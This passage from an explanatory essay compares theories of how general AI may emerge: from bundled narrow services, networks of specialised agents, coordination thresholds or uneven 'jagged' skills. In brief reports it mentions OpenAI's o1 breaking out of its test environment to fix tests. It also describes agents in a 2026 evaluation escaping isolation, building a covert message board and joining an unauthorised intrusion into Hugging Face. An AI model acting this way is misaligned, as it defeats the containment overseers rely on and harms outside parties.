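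Drexler can reply that combining abilities in one model doesn't combine the jobs it is given, because he had already allowed a translator unlimited knowledge of the world. A law firm and a hospital could rent the same model and give it different instructions and files without creating a system that has plans for both. This is a reasonable answer about control, but it means giving up the idea that generality comes from having many services, since the model would be general before anyone gave it a job.

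Ngo also thought that combining services would require broad understanding. While writing his critique, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how to divide this work between a service for understanding ideas and a service for writing essays. An overseer able to combine services for any task would have to know a great deal about the world and follow complicated plans for a long time. If it also had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

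Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer from bounded services as well. The disagreement would then be about how well a divided overseer performs. The chemical company example gives Drexler some support, since its managers can coordinate chemists without knowing much chemistry. But every one of those managers has general intelligence, so companies can't be evidence that a coordinator could do without it.

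### Lumpy tasks and lumpy innovation

The argument about merging reminded Hanson of an older one about firms. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson (2019) distinguishes *task lumpiness*, or how many tasks it is efficient for one system to handle, from the lumpiness of innovation, which his case against foom relied on. Neither implies the other, since thousands of small advances could lead to one system that does everything, and a single discovery could make it cheap to build a million narrow ones.

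Hanson thinks people who expect one giant AI are repeating the mistake of Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to end with a few enormous firms. Many people still find that outcome plausible, but economists have since studied when a firm makes something itself and when it buys from others. Making something in-house tends to be worthwhile when the work needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions, or when it is hard to write a contract for it. For example, a carmaker may build its own engines, because the engine has to change whenever the rest of the car does, but it buys its office chairs. When neither condition holds, smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and Hanson says most scholars therefore don't expect unregulated firms to become huge. He also thinks AI systems of much wider scope will need more internal structure than today's.

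The comparison is useful, but size has different drawbacks for a firm than for a model. A large firm spends a lot on meetings and managers because its knowledge is spread across thousands of people. A model that has learned both law and chemistry doesn't need meetings to combine them, and knowing both may make it better at patent work.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, argued that language models had also made innovation look lumpier than Hanson expected. Developers now pretrain one *foundation model* and then adapt it to many jobs. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task from scratch. A thousand tasks would cost $1,000 trillion, and companies would automate them slowly, starting with the most profitable. Now suppose a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but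 all thousand together cost only about $2 trillion. Companies could then go from automating almost no tasks to almost all of them very quickly.

Barnett called this one big innovation lump. But developers can spend a lot without making a large discovery, and a model may be useful long before they have spent the whole $999 billion. Barnett himself noted that generality grew gradually from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4. His example supports fast automation better than it supports sudden automation.

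### Would customers prefer an agent?

Hanson also quotes the blogger Peter McCluskey, who was mildly persuaded by Drexler but worried about delay. Drexler wants people to divide a goal such as curing cancer into narrower tasks, with a lot of help from AI, and to check that each is compatible with human welfare. McCluskey guessed that this might delay a cure by hours or months, compared with an agent that pursued the whole goal itself. He expected most people to accept the delay. He had no realistic example in which delay would create a strong incentive to use an agent, but the cancer example came close enough to unsettle him.

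High-speed trading is a better candidate, since nobody can approve trades that take microseconds. Shah reports that in such cases Drexler would automate the tactical decisions that need quick reactions and leave the important strategic ones to people. That works for trading or for braking a car, but less well if companies are racing each other and rush their strategic decisions too.

McCluskey also suspected that modularity, which helps ordinary programmers, matters less in machine learning. He proposed self-driving cars as a test. If Drexler was broadly right, their software should contain more than ten separately trained modules. The threshold is arbitrary, but few people in this debate made testable predictions. McCluskey tried to find out whether the software has that many modules, but couldn't.

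Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes a more general case for agents. Branwen argues against Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to you. He replies that people want to be at their destination, not to have directions. Human approval also limits speed. If a person accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, no improvement in the algorithm can make the process more than twice as fast. In chess contests where people teamed up with computers, the people at first chose most of the moves, and later picked from the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost through human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

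Branwen argues that agents will be more intelligent too. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and when to stop thinking will learn more from the same effort. He adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, by choosing only to answer, and can beat it whenever action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when to leave things alone, which is a strong assumption when its mistakes have consequences. Branwen also counts a network's selection of which parts of its input to focus on as a kind of action. By that standard almost every language model is already an agent, so calling a system an agent is little help in judging how dangerous it is.

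Much of this does not apply to Drexler's view, in which services can act and may themselves be agents. For example, a bounded service could drive you home. But the commercial argument does challenge the idea that services will stay bounded. If customers will pay more for a system that can take on a month's project than for one that needs instructions every hour, suppliers will keep extending the jobs. A long enough job gives a system many of the same reasons to plan ahead and gather resources as an open-ended goal would.

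### What language models changed

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. In 2023, Drexler thought his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, even though the technology had developed in ways he hadn't anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but one model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He accepted that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a single general system would be needlessly complex. He also accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

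Drexler later emphasised that generality makes specialisation easier, since developers can give a general model a narrow role with instructions or a little extra training. One general model can now do much of the range of tasks, and finding the right service often means writing the right prompt. Drexler's separation of learning from competence has held up better, since language models learned a great deal from text without having to act in the world.

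Readers of Barnett's essay disagreed about how much of the services model still held. One argued that AI had become far more unified than Drexler's report would suggest, because every copy of GPT-4 had the same memories and nearly the same values, and three big laboratories each had one big model. Barnett replied that GPT-4 was still a bounded service and that its copies were not working together towards any goal.

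Both descriptions were fair in 2023. Developers have since put much more effort into agents that carry out long tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to business incentives and user demand. It also describes how OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. So Drexler seems to have underestimated how much customers would want general agents. But customers still mostly pay for a particular piece of work, such as a repaired program or a finished report. These agents resemble his translator with deep knowledge of the world more than his many narrow systems.

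Specialised models could still become more important, because general ones cost more to run. Barnett expects companies to compress each model as far as they can while it still does its job acceptably. A translator could then be much smaller than a model that does the work of a chief executive, which might need all the generality it can get. In June 2025 Drexler described in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, an emerging ecosystem in which even being a generalist is a specialised role. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* lists among his recent ideas that coordinated small models could outcompete large ones on narrow tasks. That would bring back part of the 2019 picture. But if the small models are compressed versions of large ones, the specialised abilities came from a general one, which is the reverse of what the piecemeal view would suggest.

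### Prediction and recommendation

Drexler offered his model both as a description of how AI was developing and as advice about how to develop it. He thought it fortunate that the two agreed, since developers adopt safety measures more readily when they don't have to change direction. But combining the two makes the model hard to assess, because evidence against the description can look like evidence against the advice. Language models show that generality doesn't have to come from a collection of narrow systems, but not that it is wise to let one general system run everything.

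Drexler advises developers to keep released systems stable and to limit the information and computing power each one gets. He recommends that some systems make competing proposals while others look for flaws, and that people keep the strategic decisions. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity" and argues that people can steer it through structured workflows. He wrote in 2023 that he knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents would be safer or more valuable.

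The switch to foundation models makes some of this advice harder to follow. Drexler relied on differences between AI systems to catch mistakes and prevent collusion. If the proposer and the critic are versions of the same model, they may miss the same mistakes, and Barnett warned that faults in a base model could carry over into everything built on it. Drexler has pointed out that developers can make versions differ through training and instructions, and stop them from communicating or keeping memories. These measures should make collusion harder, but they won't necessarily remove a mistake that both versions learned in pretraining, so a company that wants an independent critic may have to rent one from a competing laboratory.

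## The view that generality will first appear in networks of specialised agents

Drexler thought a collection of services would be safer than one general agent. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from a similar picture but find it worrying. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task people routinely do. Their *patchwork AGI* hypothesis is that this ability may first appear in a group of AI agents that pass work to one another, while no agent in the group has it alone. Developers might not notice, because they mostly test models one at a time.

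Their example is a financial analysis. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the job and sends Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to work out trends from the figures and the news. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. In the example, none of the four agents could have produced the analysis alone.

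It matters why they couldn't. Agent B may be bad at statistics, or it may only lack a program for running code, in which case a single agent with all the tools might do the whole job. Tomašev and colleagues count both kinds of difference. They also point out that a scaffold built for one field often makes an agent worse in others, so agents can end up specialised even when their models are alike. Their case was stronger when they made it, because most models then couldn't reliably finish programming tasks that would take a person three hours.

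### Why specialists might come first

Like Barnett, Tomašev and colleagues expect specialised models to spread because the best general ones cost too much for most jobs. Even if the best models become much cheaper, a specialised one may still be slightly cheaper. Demand would then produce many specialised agents, and developers would focus on routers, programs that assign tasks to agents. AGI would be a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents in which no single machine had general intelligence.

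How quickly generality appears in networks of specialised agents depends partly on how easily the agents can connect. Shared standards already let them find tools and exchange messages. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains difficult, but if it comes to take almost no effort, Tomašev and colleagues think the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

The economic argument explains why cheap specialist models will exist, but not why a network of them would become general before any single model does. Companies use specialists to save money on work that a better model could already do. When no specialist can do a task, the router sends it to the best model available, so the network is about as general as that model. For a network to become general first, there must be many tasks that no single model can do but a combination of models can.

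The main sign that Tomašev and colleagues would look for is a network that routinely solves such tasks across a wide enough range of subjects. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the best teams can complete and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. They would also watch for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information, though this seems a weaker sign, since an ordinary payroll system might look the same. A network that hired people for narrow or physical jobs would still count as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, provided that the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work.

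### A threshold in the orchestrator

Tomašev and colleagues concede that the change could be gradual, if skills slowly accumulated in the network, or sudden, if someone introduced an orchestrator that was better at dividing up tasks and choosing the tools for each part. The network could then do far more with the same specialists. In that case, the orchestrator would have been the missing component, and a theory that started from separate skills would still include an integration threshold.

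Better organisation can make a large difference. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave 23 very hard mathematics problems to agents that all ran on the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Working independently, the agents solved 35% of them. A team of four solved 57%, and a team organised in phases solved 78%. Left alone, the system tended to stick to one line of reasoning, so the phased organisation made it explore alternatives and had a team check each promising answer.

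More than doubling the success rate without changing the model is impressive, but the problems were all in mathematics, and an integration threshold requires a jump across many kinds of task. Lattimer and colleagues also found that the best way to organise a team depends on the task. If so, good orchestration may be a collection of separate skills, such as running a proof team and running a software team. Swapping the orchestrator while keeping the same agents would test this directly.

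### Coordination as a separate ability

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, give coordination a threshold of its own. Their subject is the economy, and they model firms whose workers may be people or AI agents. They separate *competence*, which is how good the workers are at the tasks themselves, from *coordination*, which is how well they work together as the firm grows. In their simplest example, output per worker is

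F/m = L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^y × 1/(1+m)

where F is total output, m is the number of workers, L is competence and y is the workers' average coordination ability. The second factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly in a small firm and then levels off. Its strength is φ, which they set at 1.75. The third factor is what workers gain by building on one another's output, and the last is what they lose because each must divide attention among more colleagues.

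The last two factors multiply to (1+m)^(y−1). While y is below 1, this shrinks as the firm grows, so output per worker eventually peaks and then falls. The peak comes at

m* = φ/(1−y) − 1

The best size is six workers when y is 0.75, about 17 at 0.9, 174 at 0.99, and nearly 1,750 at 0.999. Above 1 there is no best size, because every additional worker makes the others more productive. Imas and colleagues call AI with y above 1 *supercooperative*. Greater competence raises output at every size but doesn't change which size is best.

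In their general version, which drops the particular formula, the output of a very large firm grows in proportion to m^γ. The threshold is γ = 1, where doubling the workers exactly doubles the output. They cite an estimate of γ between 0.48 and 0.68 for current AI teams, so doubling the number of agents raises output by roughly 40% to 60%. The estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner, which is a big reason for using many agents.

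In the model, when the market is extremely large and γ is below 1, many firms share the work and each one's share shrinks towards nothing. If γ is above 1, a single AI firm ends up producing almost everything. Near that threshold, a tiny improvement in coordination could therefore reorganise an economy. This result assumes an idealised market, and Imas and colleagues expect regulation, competition and limited capacity to prevent anything so extreme.

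Crossing this line would also increase how much a firm produces, whereas generality is about how many kinds of task it can do. In the model, output is a single quantity and the workers' skills don't change. Real organisations often gain breadth as they grow. For example, a hospital with six hundred staff can offer brain surgery, which a clinic with six can't. If AI networks grow in the same way, crossing a coordination threshold could also make them suddenly more general, but this effect would have to be added to the model.

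### How well agents work together now

At present, training does not easily produce the division of labour that patchwork AGI needs. Imas and colleagues report that when developers train many agents together, the agents readily fall into a *local minimum*, a mediocre solution that every small change makes worse. Here, that solution is to work independently. An agent that starts waiting for a colleague's results gains nothing until the colleague learns to send them, so training does little to reinforce the first step.

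Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents work together efficiently when each treats the others as tools, sending a clear request and getting back a result. They have trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy. This suggests that Agent A and its three helpers would work together better than an open economy of agents would.

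In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the open economy. They built four simulated settings in which several users shared a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. The agents that shared a budget did better with a team leader and clearly stated priorities. Some of the trouble may have arisen because the agents represented different people.

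Agents can organise themselves without being asked, however. Imas and colleagues describe a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents discovered a shared store of software packages and improvised a message board, where they exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They acted on false beliefs about how the test would grade them, and they didn't cleanly carry out their assigned tasks. Still, they coordinated on a large scale without a designed orchestrator, a possibility Tomašev and colleagues had raised.

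### An archipelago of experts

Some people would deny that a patchwork of narrow specialists is intelligent, however much it could do. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued in 2025 that intelligence means doing "more with less", by compressing many facts into a few ideas and reusing those ideas through analogy. Their example is the inverse square law, which describes how gravity weakens with distance and also applies to electric charges and sound. Someone who understands it in one setting can apply it in another with small changes. A system that adds a new skill for each new problem does "more with more", and they would call even an enormous one an assemblage of calculators. They also note that people can learn a new task from a few minutes of instruction, while other primates need laborious training.

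Kilov (2026) replies in *Emergence is Overrated* that this standard would exclude most human thinking. In a 1980 experiment, people read about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army into small groups that arrive from different directions. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the surrounding tissue. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions, but in one version only three of fifteen participants found it.

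Experts aren't much better than other people at tasks outside their usual work. Kilov cites studies in which experienced surgeons had little advantage on exercises designed to resemble surgery, and radiologists were no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the strongest players had the most trouble adapting. Kilov concludes that experts seem flexible mainly because they have met so many variations and have a separate routine for each. Since we call such people intelligent, he argues, to be consistent we must also call a machine made of millions of narrow modules intelligent. He uses the term "archipelago of experts" for such a machine.

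This argument is about what counts as general intelligence, and it gives little reason to expect that developers will achieve it by adding specialised modules. It also compares finished skills and leaves out how people acquire them. A surgeon whose skill at one operation doesn't carry over to the next can still train for the next one, and can also learn Portuguese. A fixed set of modules could do neither, so it would be general only across the tasks its modules already covered.

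The tumour experiment supports Kilov less than it first seems to, because most people could use the analogy once somebody pointed it out. When the experimenters told participants to use the story about the general, everyone in one experiment solved the problem, and 76% in another found at least part of the solution. Kilov would say that noticing the analogy takes knowledge of the subject. That may be true, but in a network of agents the orchestrator could be the one to notice it.

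### The coordination layer as the missing part

Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, describes a language model as a huge store of patterns and argues that adding more of them won't produce reliable reasoning. Chang thinks current AI lacks a control layer that would call up the patterns that suit the task, check that the reasoning supports the answer, and keep a record of earlier conclusions so that the system can revise them. This layer would also manage debate between agents and decide when to answer, reconsider or refuse.

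Chang expects sharp changes in behavior. Each rule a model might follow gets a score,

S = ρ − d − c log k

where ρ is how strongly the prompt supports the rule, d is how poorly the rule fits what the model has learned, k is the number of examples in the prompt and c is the cost of adding them. (Chang writes the cost as γ, which has nothing to do with the γ for firms.) The model follows the rule with the highest score, so a small change in the prompt can flip the answer. After two examples in which a minus sign meant "add", every leading model that Chang tested changed its answer to 8 − 3 from 5 to 11.

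The flip is real, but it happens within one prompt, when a model switches from one rule to another it could already follow. This is not evidence that adding a coordination layer would improve many abilities at once.

Chang's better evidence comes from mathematics problems that included false hints. GPT-5.1 followed these hints 11.4% of the time. Chang then added a judge that couldn't see the correct answers and only checked whether the model's reasoning matched its conclusion. When the two didn't match, the model had to try again. The rate of following false hints fell to zero, and the system still accepted 88% of the valid ones. In some of the original failures, the model had worked out the right answer but given the wrong one. The judge made the model more reliable, but mostly by recovering ability the model already had. Chang accepts that coordination can't supply knowledge the model never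 learned.

Chang also makes a prediction that could prove the theory wrong if it fails. On one test of causal reasoning, leading models score at least 96% for safety on questions about what was observed, but only 20% to 75% on questions about what would have happened otherwise. Chang predicts that no model will narrow this gap to within 10 points through scaling or reasoning training without an outside coordination layer.

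The largest agent project so far suggests a smaller role for the layer. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, using 10,000 agents that generated 130 billion tokens (pieces of text) in 88 hours. Noam Brown, who works on such systems at OpenAI, told Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, that using many agents allows more thinking in parallel. He said this is less efficient than using one agent with all the context, but that nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. According to Imas and colleagues, Brown attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to what a single agent can do on a long task. Chang could answer that checking matters even when only one agent is working, though the outside layer isn't necessary if training can teach a model to check itself.

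### Networks of copies

Tomašev and colleagues mention, as an advantage, that the agents in a network may be copies of one base model, which makes them less likely to work at cross purposes. This possibility is awkward for the piecemeal view. If the four agents that wrote the financial report were the same model with different instructions and tools, then the model had the breadth before anyone built the network, and the agents were specialised only in that they were given different jobs.

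Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, write that specialisation in today's AI collectives is often superficial, because it comes from giving a general model different prompts. The collectives' gains often come from working in parallel. They consider it an open question how much more a group of identical models can achieve together than separately.

In the firm model, copies of a worker can't fill one another's skill gaps. Imas and colleagues calculate competence as a harmonic mean, which a low score pulls down sharply, so a worker who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. If this coder is paired with a writer who scores 1 at coding and 9 at writing, the team averages 5 on both skills and has a competence of 5. If the coder is paired with a copy, the averages are still 9 and 1, so competence stays at 1.8. Copies can still benefit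 from dividing up the work.

Copies can also explore different ideas and catch one another's mistakes, as the mathematics teams did. That helps them use an ability more reliably, but it doesn't show that the network can do kinds of work the model can't. So a network of copies supports the piecemeal view only weakly, and its breadth is better evidence for the generalist view. The patchwork hypothesis requires agents with different abilities, probably because developers trained them separately.

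The copies' poor cooperation is somewhat better evidence for the piecemeal view. Imas and colleagues cite a test covering 44 occupations in which leading models matched or beat experienced professionals on 48% to 71% of well-defined tasks. Yet teams of agents still lose track of context when they hand work over, and they fail to check one another's results. We would expect this if coordination were a separate skill that needed its own training. But human teams have the same problems, even though their members all have general intelligence.

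## Uneven skills within a single model

A single model's skills are uneven even before it becomes part of a network. It can match professionals at a well-defined task but do badly at handing work over to a copy of itself. Some researchers think general intelligence will arrive just as unevenly. AI is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and it catches up on the weaker ones at different times. If that continues, there will be no particular month in which AI becomes generally intelligent.

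### The jagged frontier

In 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, a software engineer named Anuradha Weeraman told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk, which would have left the car behind. Metz (2026) reports both results in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*.

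The name for this pattern comes from a 2023 field experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran with management consultants. As Gans (2026) recounts in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similar. The researchers called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier". The business professor Ethan Mollick, who helped coin the term, explains in *The Shape of AI* (2025) that AI's strengths and weaknesses don't match people's sense of what is difficult. So a manager can't predict where a model will fail by asking which parts of a job she finds hard.

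Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, wrote about this unevenness in 2024. Metz quotes him contrasting AI with people, whose abilities he described as highly correlated and improving together from birth to adulthood. This overstates how even people's abilities are, since plenty of good engineers can't spell, but few of them would make a mistake as basic as walking to the repair shop and leaving the car at home.

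### Reasons for expecting the gaps to last

In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner describes models that scored about 50% on PhD-level questions but struggled to say whether two lines crossed once or twice. Many people expect such gaps to disappear soon. Some predict a "drop-in remote worker" that can do whatever a person can do online. Others expect AI to automate its own research and then fix its remaining weaknesses. Toner thinks they might be right, but she gives four reasons for doubt.

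Some work is much easier to check than other work. A program can test code in seconds, while a business strategy may take years to fail. Some work also comes with its context written down. A code base is text that can be pasted into a model, but Toner's colleague who manages university grants has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to phone. Adversaries matter too, because an enemy has good reason to trick a military system, a problem that a scientist's research assistant doesn't face.

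Toner's last reason is that AI's physical skills lag behind its mental ones, and that physical and mental work are hard to separate. Her husband, a chemist, builds a part, finds that it doesn't quite work and builds another. She doubts that an AI without decades of such tinkering could advise him well. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

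Only the point about checking is mainly about how models acquire skills. A brilliant new employee wouldn't know the university's grant system either, and nobody would conclude that her mind was a collection of separate parts. But she would learn it within a few months, whereas a model with frozen weights has to rely on whatever notes its scaffold supplies, so its difficulty with context may be a memory problem.

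Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, and that it could be very disruptive before then. She compares the transition to hot and cold fluids mixing. The temperature will eventually even out, but for a long time there are hot and cold patches, and it matters a great deal which one you are in.

### DeepMind's jaggedness index

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a single number for this unevenness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start by putting every task on a common scale. If a model scores x on a task where people average μ with a standard deviation of σ, its normalised score is

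z = (x − μ)/σ

This is the number of human standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average. They cap z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman skill doesn't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index is then the standard deviation of the capped scores across N tasks:

J = √[(1/N) Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²]

where z̄ is their mean. A model that is two standard deviations better than people at everything has a J of 0, and so does one that is two standard deviations worse at everything.

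Their worked example compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with people on the AIME, a mathematics contest, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Human contestants average 6.24 on the AIME, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and the model scored 13.20. On the puzzles, people average 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 41%.

- Maths: (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99, or about the top 3% of contestants.
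- Visual reasoning: (41 − 64.2)/22.8 = −1.02, or about the bottom 16% of people.

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the scores, which is about 1.50. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 in maths and 0.47 in visual reasoning, so its J is 0.91. It did better than the previous model at both tasks, but improved much more at the one where the previous model had been weak.

Two tasks are too few to show whether AI's skills are becoming more even, and Morris and colleagues use the example only to illustrate the method. The tests' maximum scores also distort the results. The highest possible AIME score is 15, so no model can get more than 2.50 in maths. Gemini 3 Pro was already close to that limit, so it could have gained much only in visual reasoning. A model with perfect marks on both tests would still have a J of 0.47, because one test leaves more room above the human average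 than the other.

The choice of people also matters. AIME contestants are unusually good at maths. Against ordinary adults, both models would probably hit the cap of 3, raising J from 1.50 and 0.91 to 2.01 and 1.26. An index based on hundreds of tasks would be less sensitive to any one choice, but somebody would still have to choose the tasks.

### Profiles across many abilities

A profile of separate scores keeps detail that a single number loses. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and weights each at 10%, so a total score of 100% means AGI.

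| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total score more than doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but three of the ten abilities didn't improve. Some of the gains clearly came from separate work. GPT-5's 6 points for hearing, for instance, come from processing sound, which GPT-4 couldn't do. The gains in mathematics and reasoning are harder to interpret, because one underlying improvement could have produced both.

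Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia if it can't store new memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total is a plain average of the ten scores, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, would give GPT-5 zero. Developers also hide weak abilities behind strong ones, for instance by putting a whole code base into a model's working memory because it has no lasting memory of the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think this creates an illusion of generality that breaks down when a task takes days or weeks.

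More recently, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) profiled six AI systems from Google and OpenAI in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*. They had two language models rate, from 0 to 5, how much each of 19,535 test questions demanded of various abilities. They then used a statistical model to estimate, from each system's right and wrong answers, how demanding a question that system could handle. All six systems had similar profiles, with strong knowledge, language and social understanding but weak planning and reasoning about objects.

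The shared profile is less informative than it looks, because Prunty and colleagues don't assume that equal scores on different abilities mean equal skill, and they had no human scores for comparison. Comparing models on the same ability is safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning, almost two levels of difficulty above the next best model, but the six models differed relatively little in knowledge and language. So planning can improve a lot while other abilities hardly change, as we would expect if the piecemeal view is right. However, most of the models were small or already old when they were tested, and the best models might give different results.

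### Training one domain at a time

Much of the unevenness comes from how developers train models. In his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy wrote that evolution shaped human brains for the survival of a tribe in the jungle, whereas developers train language models to imitate text, collect rewards in maths puzzles and win users' approval. He expected abilities to "spike" near subjects where a program can check the answer, because reinforcement learning works best there.

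Developers also choose which skills to strengthen. In *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a supply chain of companies that build training environments for particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who compared this to the era of expert systems. Programmers once wrote down experts' knowledge as rules, as Lenat did for Cyc, and laboratories now pay doctors and scientists to write questions and example answers.

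Patel thought this posed a dilemma for anyone who expected AGI soon. He argued that there is little point in teaching models Excel in advance if they will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, AGI isn't close. His example was a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her this would be easy to train for. Patel replied that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for every small part of their jobs, which differ between laboratories and from day to day.

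The dilemma is slightly weaker than it sounds. Even a model that could learn Excel on the job might as well learn it once, before the developer makes a million copies. Patel granted this for common tools, but not for knowledge specific to one company. A commenter suggested that training in enough different environments might eventually produce a general ability to cope with new situations, much as pretraining on enough text produced common sense. In that case, laboratories that appear to be adding separate skills could be building a generally capable model.

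Patel has since changed his mind about timing. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and a major reason is the speed of progress in mathematics. That progress has been remarkably fast, and includes OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. But a theory of uneven progress would predict the fastest gains in mathematics, because a proof is either right or wrong. Progress in mathematics is strong evidence about AI research only if the two fields are similar enough.

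Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. These are first results, and reviewers reject many human papers too. Still, the test covers whether agents can choose a question worth answering, which checkable benchmarks leave out.

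Another explanation for the gaps is that the data lacks the necessary information. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that some brain functions shape what people do but are hard to infer from behavior alone, so a model that learns from behavior tends to miss them. Their list includes lifelong learning, awareness of one's own thinking, and social reasoning. Including social reasoning seems at odds with the strong social scores that Prunty and colleagues found, although answering written questions about a character's beliefs is probably easier than handling a tense meeting.

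Both explanations are about what developers put into models, so a gap may exist only because nobody has worked on it yet. In March 2026, the AI researcher François Chollet released ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles with no instructions. Ordinary people could solve all of them, but leading AI systems couldn't master any. Chollet told Metz that AI has "a lot of different skills" but lacks general intelligence. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The gap closed in eight months, but the scores don't show whether the model had learned one more skill or had become better at learning unfamiliar games.

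### The rising floor

People who think jaggedness matters little point out that models are improving at everything. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. The best score on it rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If this continues, even the weakest skills could pass the human level. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes a hypothetical system in the 99th percentile of people on all ten mental faculties it considers. Such a system could be as jagged as today's models, but it would be odd to deny that it was general.

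But this kind of index measures a general level, which can rise while the weakest skill doesn't improve. GPT-5's total rose even though its memory storage score stayed at zero. Mollick thinks the weakest skill often determines what AI can do in practice, because an AI that fails at one critical part of a job can't automate the whole job, however good it is at the rest. He was responding to Tomas Pueyo, who had argued that AI's growing abilities would eventually make such gaps irrelevant.

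Another objection is that jaggedness depends on the standard of comparison. Morris and colleagues call it "an inherently anthropocentric concept", since a model counts as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern. People would look very jagged if they were compared with bats, because they are far better at algebra and far worse at catching moths in the dark.

Comparing AI's abilities with people's is a reasonable way to forecast its effects on work, because people designed most jobs around human abilities. The comparison is much less useful for finding out what intelligence consists of, because a model with one powerful general ability and very unusual training would also look uneven next to a person. Uneven performance is therefore better evidence about when AI will overtake people at different tasks than about whether its skills are separate.

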